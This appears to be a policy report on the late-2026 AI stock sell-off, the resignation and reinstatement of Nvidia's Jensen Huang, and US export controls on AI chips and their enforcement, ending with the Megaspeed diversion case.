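AI shares were falling well before people were talking about Huang's private life. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a sell-off in companies involved in building data centres on 5 November, a week before the resignation. *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index finished that week with its fourth weekly loss in a row. By then Nvidia had lost about $1.25 trillion in market value since its October peak, almost half of the $2.7 trillion it had lost by 20 November.

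The first reaction to the resignation was mild outside Nvidia. On 13 November the S&P 500 slipped 0.4 per cent, six of its eleven sectors rose, and the index ended the week with its biggest weekly gain since August, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). However, the index fell on seven trading days in a row up to 20 November, starting on the day Huang resigned.

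Fears about data-centre spending are the best explanation for the 7.6 per cent fall in the other companies. Investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the money going into it. High interest rates were making that money more expensive, and candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction had just won federal and state races. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, reported that Micron and Broadcom fell on 20 November, but so did the optical-equipment maker Corning, the energy provider Bloom Energy and the AI developer Anthropic, which lost 9.1 per cent on its second day of trading. Corning's sales depend on how many data centres get built, not on who runs Nvidia. Choe (2026), in *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days*, reported that Nvidia itself fell 2.9 per cent on 18 November despite better earnings than analysts had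 expected.

The accounting news came last and hit Nvidia hardest. On the afternoon of 20 November, Reuters reported that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, were examining Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia closed down 14 per cent that day, according to Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*. It had been down about 10 per cent for the week until then, so Friday accounted for more than half of the week's loss. The report did not cause all of Friday's fall, though, since the main Japanese and South Korean indexes had each dropped more than 5 per cent overnight.

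Phillips recalled that when Nvidia disclosed an SEC inquiry in February 2002, its shares fell 8 per cent the next day and 81 per cent within a year, though the SEC closed the case without a fine. The dotcom bust was already under way and probably caused much of that decline. The market's reaction on 4 December 2026 is a better guide. Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent after it gave notice that its quarterly report would be late. Huang had been back for eleven days, so his return had not settled investors' doubts about the accounts.

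New American curbs on chip exports were the remaining cause. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) lists them alongside data-centre spending and the SEC, without separating their effects. The curbs took effect on 19 November and cover data centres outside China that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia's forecasts left out sales of data-centre chips to China, but the company may well have been counting on sales to these data centres elsewhere. The curbs' effect is therefore hard to estimate, and it was probably small compared with a fall that also hit Japanese shares and American energy companies. Most important for compute governance, the administration left the curbs in force while it was working to get Huang his job back.

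### Why Trump stepped in

Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to Nvidia's directors "and I convinced them". He said he had intervened because he worried that Huang's departure was dragging the stock market down, and that a Chinese firm might hire Huang and put the United States behind in AI. He argued that this case differed from other corporate scandals because of "the vast amount of knowledge" in Huang's brain, and said that the administration had investigated thoroughly and found no security risk. On 1 December he said that he had prevented a "market collapse", Casiano and Sorace reported in *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* (2026).

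Concern about the wider market may explain why Trump kept lobbying, but it doesn't easily explain why he started. He began almost immediately after 12 November, in a week when the S&P 500 rose. Nvidia's shares were falling, but their 8.6 per cent weekly fall came later.

The market fall seems to have had more effect on the directors. Trump said the fall in AI shares had helped him make his case. The board refused while the selling was still under way and agreed on the first trading day after the worst of it, by which time Nvidia's shareholders had lost about $1.5 trillion in two weeks. Directors answer to shareholders, so it would have been hard to keep refusing a change that investors plainly wanted. In this case the falling share price gave the government influence over the company, whereas accounts of Nvidia's economic weight usually describe the company's influence over the government.

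Trump's claim to have averted a collapse is harder to assess because nobody can know what would have happened without him. The loss up to 20 November was large but bearable. It wiped out about $5.2 trillion. If households spend three cents less for each dollar lost, that would cut their spending by at most $155 billion a year, or half a per cent of GDP, with Nvidia accounting for $27 billion of the cut. Futures were already up on Monday morning, and BigGo Finance noted that the S&P 500 has usually rebounded strongly after weekly falls of 5 per cent or more. But hedge funds had been selling as prices fell and might have continued. Trump may have shortened the sell-off, but there is little evidence that he prevented a collapse.

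After the rebound, investors went back to worrying about AI. Nvidia and other AI shares fell on 24 November while much of the rest of the market rose, according to Choe's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026). The S&P 500 ended the month still about 6 per cent below its October high, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026).

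Other motives are possible. Trump owned Nvidia shares, and Huang had given money to the White House ballroom project. Trump is also unusually attentive to share prices. Madhani and Rugaber wrote that the market's ups and downs have shaped his decisions on tariffs and the war with Iran. Another president facing the same fall might have left the board alone, so generalising from this case to other governments would be rash.

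The intervention also required little of the administration, which spent no public money and relaxed no rule. Nvidia's sales were at a record, and it was in no danger of failing. South Korea's government prepared a fund to stabilise the market after the country's main share index dropped 7.95 per cent, but Trump needed only to talk to a board. If a rule had caused the fall, helping the shares would have meant delaying or dropping the rule and giving up whatever it was for. The episode shows that this president will act for Nvidia's shares when he has to give up little. It doesn't show how much policy he would give up for them, though the unchanged export curbs are slight evidence that there is a limit.

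### Objections in Congress

Members of both parties attacked the decision the same day, mainly over national security. Texas Republican John Cornyn asked on social media, "No national security risk? Based on what?" John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, asked which officials had advised the board and what they had told it (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill*). Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat who will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, called the decision "reckless" and asked the administration for the same information.

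Most senior Republicans kept quiet. The more forceful Republican critics tended to be leaving office, such as Cornyn, who had lost his primary, and Don Bacon of Nebraska, who is retiring (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*). Curtis and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota are exceptions, with Senate terms that run until January 2031.

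Cramer argued that Nvidia's board now bears the legal and reputational risk of employing Huang, but the national security risk passes to the military and the public. Nvidia's shareholders gained about $950 billion on the day of the announcement. If the government's assurance about Huang turns out to be wrong, most of the harm will fall on people who got none of that money. Cramer concluded that Congress should pass "the strictest export controls possible".

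Several Democrats accused Trump of putting share prices ahead of national security. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said Trump was selling out national security "to keep the stock market high". Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote that powerful people should not escape export controls "just because it props up the stock price" (Cooper and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target*). Trump did name the stock market among his reasons, which supports part of the accusation. There is less support for the charge that Huang has escaped the controls. The investigations of Nvidia continued, a spokesperson for the House Intelligence Committee said the reinstatement "changes nothing", and Huang still had to testify to the Senate on 3 December.

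Democrats take control of Congress in January, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate the reinstatement. Investors had already begun to allow for tougher treatment of the industry, citing the election results as one reason for selling AI shares in November. Share prices may therefore reflect some of the loss that stricter rules would cause. If so, shares could fall less on the day Congress passes such rules than the November figures suggest.

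## Export controls: how the rules are written, licensed and reversed

Most decisions about Nvidia's exports come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on chips. Since August 2022, BIS has tightened the rules on AI chips at least six times and loosened them three times, all three between May 2025 and January 2026. Nvidia's revenue grew in the year after each tightening that is at least a year old, and the company was not in trouble at the time of any of the loosenings.

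### How BIS writes a rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers over exports. Most American agencies must publish a draft rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, but the act exempts export controls from this requirement. BIS therefore usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect within days or weeks, and reads the comments afterwards.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answered 43 comments on the agency's rule of 7 October 2022. Some companies said that only a few specialists could understand the rule, and others asked for more notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. When plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP, a Washington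 think tank.

BIS consults companies privately, through technical advisory committees that include industry experts. It said it had worked with them extensively to revise the chip limits after 2022. The government needs this help because the companies understand the chips better, but it probably gives them an early idea of where a limit will fall.

BIS can act faster still by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular product now needs a licence. The letter binds the company immediately, and the public may learn of it only when the company discloses it to investors. The government used such letters to restrict Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022 and its H20 in April 2025.

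A sale that needs a licence may still go ahead. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of approval, some case by case and some with a presumption of denial, which almost always leads to refusal. It can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, even if the technical limit stays the same.

### Measuring a chip

BIS rates AI chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP:

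*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation*

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip usually does about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels this difference, so a designer can't get under a limit by quoting the speed in another format. If the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest.

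The main limit since 2022 has been a TPP of 4,800. For two of Nvidia's chips, the calculation with 16-bit numbers is:

- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the limit
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400, half the limit

Nvidia designed the H20 to come in under the rules, and it was not the first chip Nvidia had designed that way.

### How a fixed limit produces a new chip

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit, at about 5,000, and exactly at the second. Nvidia kept the chip's TPP the same but cut the link speed to 400, which made the resulting A800 legal to sell in China. In 2023 it did the same with the H100. The resulting H800 had a TPP of 15,800, but its slower links kept it outside the rule.

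Link speed matters because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly make up for slow links with better software, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. IFP calculated that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. This made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. The lower of the two restricted categories now started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just below the first threshold on TPP and the second on density.

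The H20 also has faster memory than the H100. A model answering questions has to reread its parameters from memory for every word it produces, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. IFP found that the H20 was about 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at this work, known as inference. Inference has also become part of training, because developers now use models to generate practice material for other models.

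Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a chip was redesigned around a limit, she would restrict it the next day. But Nvidia's H20 stayed legal until April 2025. The letter that stopped it also covered any chip with similar memory or link speeds, and the rule of January 2026 set a numerical limit on memory speed, as IFP had proposed. Each new measure closes one gap, but BIS can write it only after learning which feature of the chip matters, and Nvidia's engineers usually know that first.

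### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before the end of the Biden administration, BIS extended the licence requirement to most of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, placed countries in three groups. Close allies faced few limits, most other countries got quotas, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. Nvidia publicly criticised the rule. For a firm that sells nearly everything it can make, quotas in about a hundred countries were a bigger long-term threat than another restriction on China.

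Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm summary. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also a law firm publication, reports that the industry and allied governments had both protested.

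BIS left the rule on the books, though, and for eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May confirmed that chips for companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever the companies used them, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule only on 19 November 2026.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

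By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. IFP argued that most of these sales were already illegal, because a separate rule forbade sending such chips to a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. To stay below that size, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. The US government reached a similar view in April and told Nvidia it needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

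In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all. Jensen Huang had recently met President Trump, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to talks with Beijing about rare earths, metals that China restricts and American manufacturers need. The licences came in August, after Nvidia agreed to pay the government part of the revenue. Diplomacy and lobbying explain the reversal better than fear for Nvidia's financial health, since it had just become the first company worth more than $4 trillion.

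Washington's reversal allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again, but Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s between August and October 2025.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the limit to include it.

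An exporter has to certify that:

- the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers;
- shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped of the same product to American users;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. The cap will not grow much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

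The condition about American orders is hard to meet in a shortage. In a slump there are few American orders to delay, so licences become easier to obtain just when Nvidia most needs Chinese customers. This would support the company, though BIS probably didn't intend it to.

The table shows the strongest data-centre chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China at each stage.

| Period | Strongest legal chip | TPP |
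|---|---|---|
| Before August 2022 | A100 | 5,000 |
| From early 2023 | H800 | 15,800 |
| From October 2023 | H20 | 2,400 |
| From April 2025 | None | – |
| From August 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,400 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 |

Export controls have covered more products, countries and activities since 2022, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend as one of expansion. But the maximum TPP available to China in 2026 is the same as it was in mid-2023, and the H200 has much faster links and memory than the H800 did. China has still fallen behind what American companies can buy, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips have more than twice the H200's TPP and BIS still refuses to license them for China.

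### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on chips in Malaysia over the internet. The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been nearly three times the limit, so the rule leaves room for ordinary business use but not for training a large model.

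Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share a workload. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with buyers the rules don't allow. Sales there to companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters have to report them.

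BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although BIS normally writes its own rules. The Treasury, which is responsible for financial markets, therefore tightened the controls on Nvidia in the same week that its secretary, Scott Bessent, was helping to get Huang reinstated.

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

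Nvidia's shares fell on the first trading day after each tightening up to 2025. The table compares those falls with the company's revenue in the four quarters before and after. The two tightenings of 2025 share one pair of revenue figures, for the financial years ending in January 2025 and January 2026.

| Trading day | Tightening | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
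| 1 Sept 2022 | Letter on A100 and H100 | −7.7% | +0.3% | $29.7bn | $32.7bn |
| 7 Oct 2022 | First general rule | −8.0% | −2.8% | $28.6bn | $44.9bn |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Density limit, ban on H800 | −4.7% | 0.0% | $44.9bn | $113.3bn |
| 13 Jan 2025 | Diffusion rule | −2.0% | +0.2% | $130.5bn | $215.9bn |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Letter on H20 | −6.9% | −2.2% | $130.5bn | $215.9bn |

On average Nvidia fell about 5 percentage points more than the index. This probably overstates the effect of the controls, because other news may also have affected the shares. On 7 October 2022, for example, AMD had just warned of weak sales of personal computers. At Nvidia's value in mid-November 2026, a 5 per cent fall would cost shareholders about $200 billion and take 0.3 percentage points off the S&P 500. If households cut their spending by three cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend $6 billion a year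 less, or about 0.02 per cent of American GDP. The fall in Nvidia's shares after a typical export control is therefore far too small to harm the economy through the stock market.

Nvidia's shares also returned to their earlier price after each fall. This took ten weeks after the September 2022 letter and about three weeks or less after each of the other falls.

Nvidia's sales rose because demand for AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they might have risen even faster without the controls. Nvidia expected the H20 ban to cost it $8 billion of sales in the quarter from May to July 2025, when its revenue came to $46.7 billion. If it could have supplied those chips without selling fewer of its other products, the ban cut its revenue by about 15 per cent ($8 billion of a possible $54.7 billion). Even so, revenue was 56 per cent higher than a year before.

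IFP doubted that a ban would cost Nvidia much, since factory capacity freed from H20s would go to chips for other customers. This was broadly right over a year, but Nvidia had already made or ordered many H20s, and a chip designed for China has few buyers elsewhere. Designing chips to stay within the limits let Nvidia keep its Chinese sales for longer, but increased its losses when the limits were next tightened.

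China's share of Nvidia's revenue, counted by billing address, fell from 26 per cent in the financial year to January 2022 to 21, 17 and 13 per cent in the next three years, and to about 5 per cent in the quarter to October 2025. Sales to China fell from $7.1 billion to $5.8 billion and then tripled to $17.1 billion by the year to January 2025. China kept buying H800s and H20s, but the rest of Nvidia's business grew faster. Billing addresses miss some sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the true share is probably higher. The decline was steeper in data centres, where Nvidia put China and the other restricted countries at 20 to 25 per cent of revenue before October 2023 and now assumes almost none in its forecasts.

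A new restriction on sales to China would therefore cost Nvidia much less than the same restriction would have cost in 2022. This doesn't apply to restrictions on sales to Singapore, Malaysia or the Gulf states, because Nvidia's forecasts include sales there.

### The New York Fed's event study

Nvidia's experience may be unusual, so it helps to look at a larger group of companies. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report first circulated as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studies American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on a restricted list. The main such list is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive US technology without a licence.

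The study estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, using a period that ended 50 days before the announcement. It then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. Across 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, the shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than expected. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and it lasted to the end of the twenty days. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

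Crosignani and colleagues also compared these suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no restricted customers. Over the next three years the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to the others. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average value. Banks lent them less and charged them more. The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed. They found no new customers elsewhere to make up for the loss.

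Because it compares suppliers with similar companies, this study is better evidence than Nvidia's raw revenue that controls can do real damage. But it mostly measures the loss of particular customers, whereas the AI chip rules stop sales of particular products to a whole country. Its data also end before the AI boom, and the average supplier was worth only about $34 billion ($857 million ÷ 0.025). The most important difference is that the suppliers had difficulty replacing lost customers, while Nvidia has had customers waiting since 2023. If demand for AI chips fell below what Nvidia could make, its position would be much closer to theirs.

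In a follow-up study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025) found that the risk from export controls can affect even broadly diversified mutual funds.

### Nvidia's argument about Chinese rivals

Nvidia's main objection to the controls is that they will harm its long-term position. Huang argues that Chinese developers barred from buying Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, and that Huawei will use the revenue to make better ones. He says developers will write their software for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Chinese companies will then sell both the chips and the software abroad. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. In a comment on BIS's 2022 rule, a member of Congress had passed on a constituent's similar warning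 that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap.

Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies restricted by US export controls quickly replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from their existing non-American suppliers. Domestic chips now outsell foreign ones in China.

However, a larger market share doesn't give Huawei more chips to sell. IFP wrote in 2025 that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60 per cent as well as the H100 at inference, and that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for only about a million of them. Other American controls, on chipmaking equipment and on TSMC's work for Chinese customers, limit how many chips it can make. At its late 2025 sales rate, Huawei would need about seven quarters to sell as much computing power as the H200s that the January rule would allow into China.

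Selling more American chips also may not keep China dependent on them. Tang and Tran judged that the H200 decision eases Chinese companies' current shortage of computing power but does not appear to change Beijing's drive for its own chips. Chinese officials approved imports selectively and sometimes required buyers to purchase domestic chips too. H20 sales also failed to recover in late 2025, which supports the same conclusion. A government that wants its own chip industry can limit imports while its factories catch up and use the chips it does import to train models in the meantime.

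The controls have probably helped Huawei win customers, but the limits on its manufacturing have probably had more effect on how much computing power China has. Nvidia's argument will get stronger if Huawei learns to make good chips in large numbers. Even then, it would be an argument about Nvidia's future profits and America's technological lead, and would give no reason to think that a restriction on China would threaten American financial stability.

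### Chip bills in the annual defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. In July 2026 senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text.

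The MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment from allied countries, and the Chip Security Act, on the location of exported chips, would accompany the OVERWATCH Act. Beijing protested that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree to adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill. He backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include them and that the final text could appear within days. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.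 Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a much better chance there than as separate bills.

The OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would cost Nvidia almost nothing, since BIS already refuses to license those chips, but it would limit the executive branch's power to loosen controls without Congress. BIS dropped the diffusion rule with an announcement, allowed H20 sales by granting licences and opened the way for H200 sales by changing a review policy, all without a vote. Under the act, a president who wanted to offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks, or to let Nvidia sell them in China during a slump, would have to go back to Congress first.

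## Enforcement: catching and punishing diversion

Diversion usually begins with a lawful sale to a company in a third country. The US government can blacklist the buyer, fine the seller, prosecute the people responsible, or cut a firm off from American exports altogether. Even a record fine would barely reduce the profits of a company of Nvidia's size. A full cut-off would do so much damage that the government could hardly keep it in force.

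### How officials find diverted chips

BIS learns about diversion from trade data, tips, companies' own reports and *end-use checks*, in which its officers visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and who is using them. The officers need the host government's cooperation. A check shows where the chips are on the day of the visit, which is weak evidence of where they will be a year later. BIS can punish a buyer just for obstructing a check. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS had blacklisted companies partly for misleading its officers during these visits.

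The agency is small for the job. Congress gave it $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before. It has fewer than 600 staff to license and police all controlled exports, from aircraft parts to software, and only about a dozen of its officers work abroad. Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the biggest current case, bought Nvidia hardware worth about twenty times the agency's annual budget.

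Exporters therefore do much of the checking themselves, and they have a legal reason to. Until November 2026 most sales of AI chips to Singapore needed no licence, so a seller broke the rules only if it knew where the chips were really going. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) explained that, under export law, a company counts as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true. A seller that ignores obvious warning signs can therefore be liable, but prosecutors still have to show what the seller was aware of, which is hard when the chips passed through several companies.

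### The Entity List and the committee behind it

The government can put a company on the Entity List without a trial or proof of wrongdoing. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out in an October rule. The company usually learns of the decision when it takes effect.

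The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the Entity List and which to remove. Its members are the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee, and a majority vote is enough to add a company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List*. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote.

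A listing can change how a company behaves. In 2024 BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, after what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described as significant reforms to its governance and business. But the list works only if BIS keeps it up to date, because trading networks change their intermediaries. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a note from the think tank CSIS, Koren and Spicher (2026) calculated that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, then added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The pause followed a trade truce between Trump and Xi Jinping. Commerce also suspended a rule that would have extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, adding about 20,000 companies in China alone.

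### Fines, prison and denial orders

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil fine for each violation at about $374,000 (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large shipment of chips, the cap is twice the shipment's value. Deliberate violations are crimes under the Act, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

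BIS can also issue a *denial order*, which bars a company from any transaction involving goods or technology subject to American export rules. It is the harshest of these measures because it reaches everyone who deals with the company. But it still needs policing. FreightWaves' *BIS adds 12 to Entity List* describes buyers in the United Arab Emirates who obtained American goods for the Iranian airline Mahan Air while it was under such an order.

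The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November, said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. It also said that fines in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The increase can hardly refer to total fines, because a single fine under Biden was $300 million, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion, far more than the fines in the best-known cases since. The figure may be an average, or it may leave out the largest case.

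### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. It rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) ran the company, was a director from March to November 2023 and left in August 2025, according to Liang (2026) in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

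Bloomberg, which Liang cites, found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025, and called it Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) put the number of chips at more than 136,000. That is roughly $34,000 each, about the launch price of an H100. If each chip is counted as one H100, they would make up about a fifth of Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled computing power even if all of them had gone to China, which nobody has shown. Most of the smuggling in that estimate must then have involved other buyers.

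AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carried a Reuters report that internal records show $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that the total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions. About $300 million of it is for agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The total is therefore a better measure of the scale of the business than of the number of chips.

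### Seventeen months from inspection to listing

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

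Most accounts of the following months come from unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025. The email said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, had given permission to contact them. The staff declined Nvidia's request for a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026), but the evidence so far shows only that the company asked for a meeting and was refused.

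*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and distributors, and its decision to cut off a customer binds only Nvidia. An Entity List entry binds every seller of American technology, so adding Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 could have stopped at least some of these imports.

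Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). The Treasury, State and Defense could have won with three of the five votes on the committee that votes on listings, but only if the Treasury took its seat. Without the Treasury, State and Defense had two of four votes, which is not a majority. The Trade Representative has no seat. Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS drafts and publishes the rule, so a reluctant Commerce secretary can delay a listing without losing a vote.

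Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly argued that tougher rules would worsen the trade war with China. According to the New York Times, he also resisted cancelling a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, because doing so would stop the shipment of 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department says it has enforced its rules aggressively. When asked about Lutnick and the listing, Trump said, "He might have delayed it".

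The Oracle story is the best evidence that Commerce was protecting Nvidia. The Megaspeed delay is weaker evidence, because Nvidia said it had already stopped selling to the company, so it had little to lose from a listing. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports over nearly three years was also small compared with Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion in a single year. BIS wasn't listing anyone else, either. Rogelberg notes that Lutnick had held back listings of more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, and Megaspeed's listing was the first since October 2025, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. At the earlier pace, BIS would have added companies about a dozen times in that period. The truce with Beijing explains a general halt better than concern for one American company does.

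BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms on 23 November 2026, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, welcomed the decision and said that Commerce still had to explain the delay (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

### What the listing establishes

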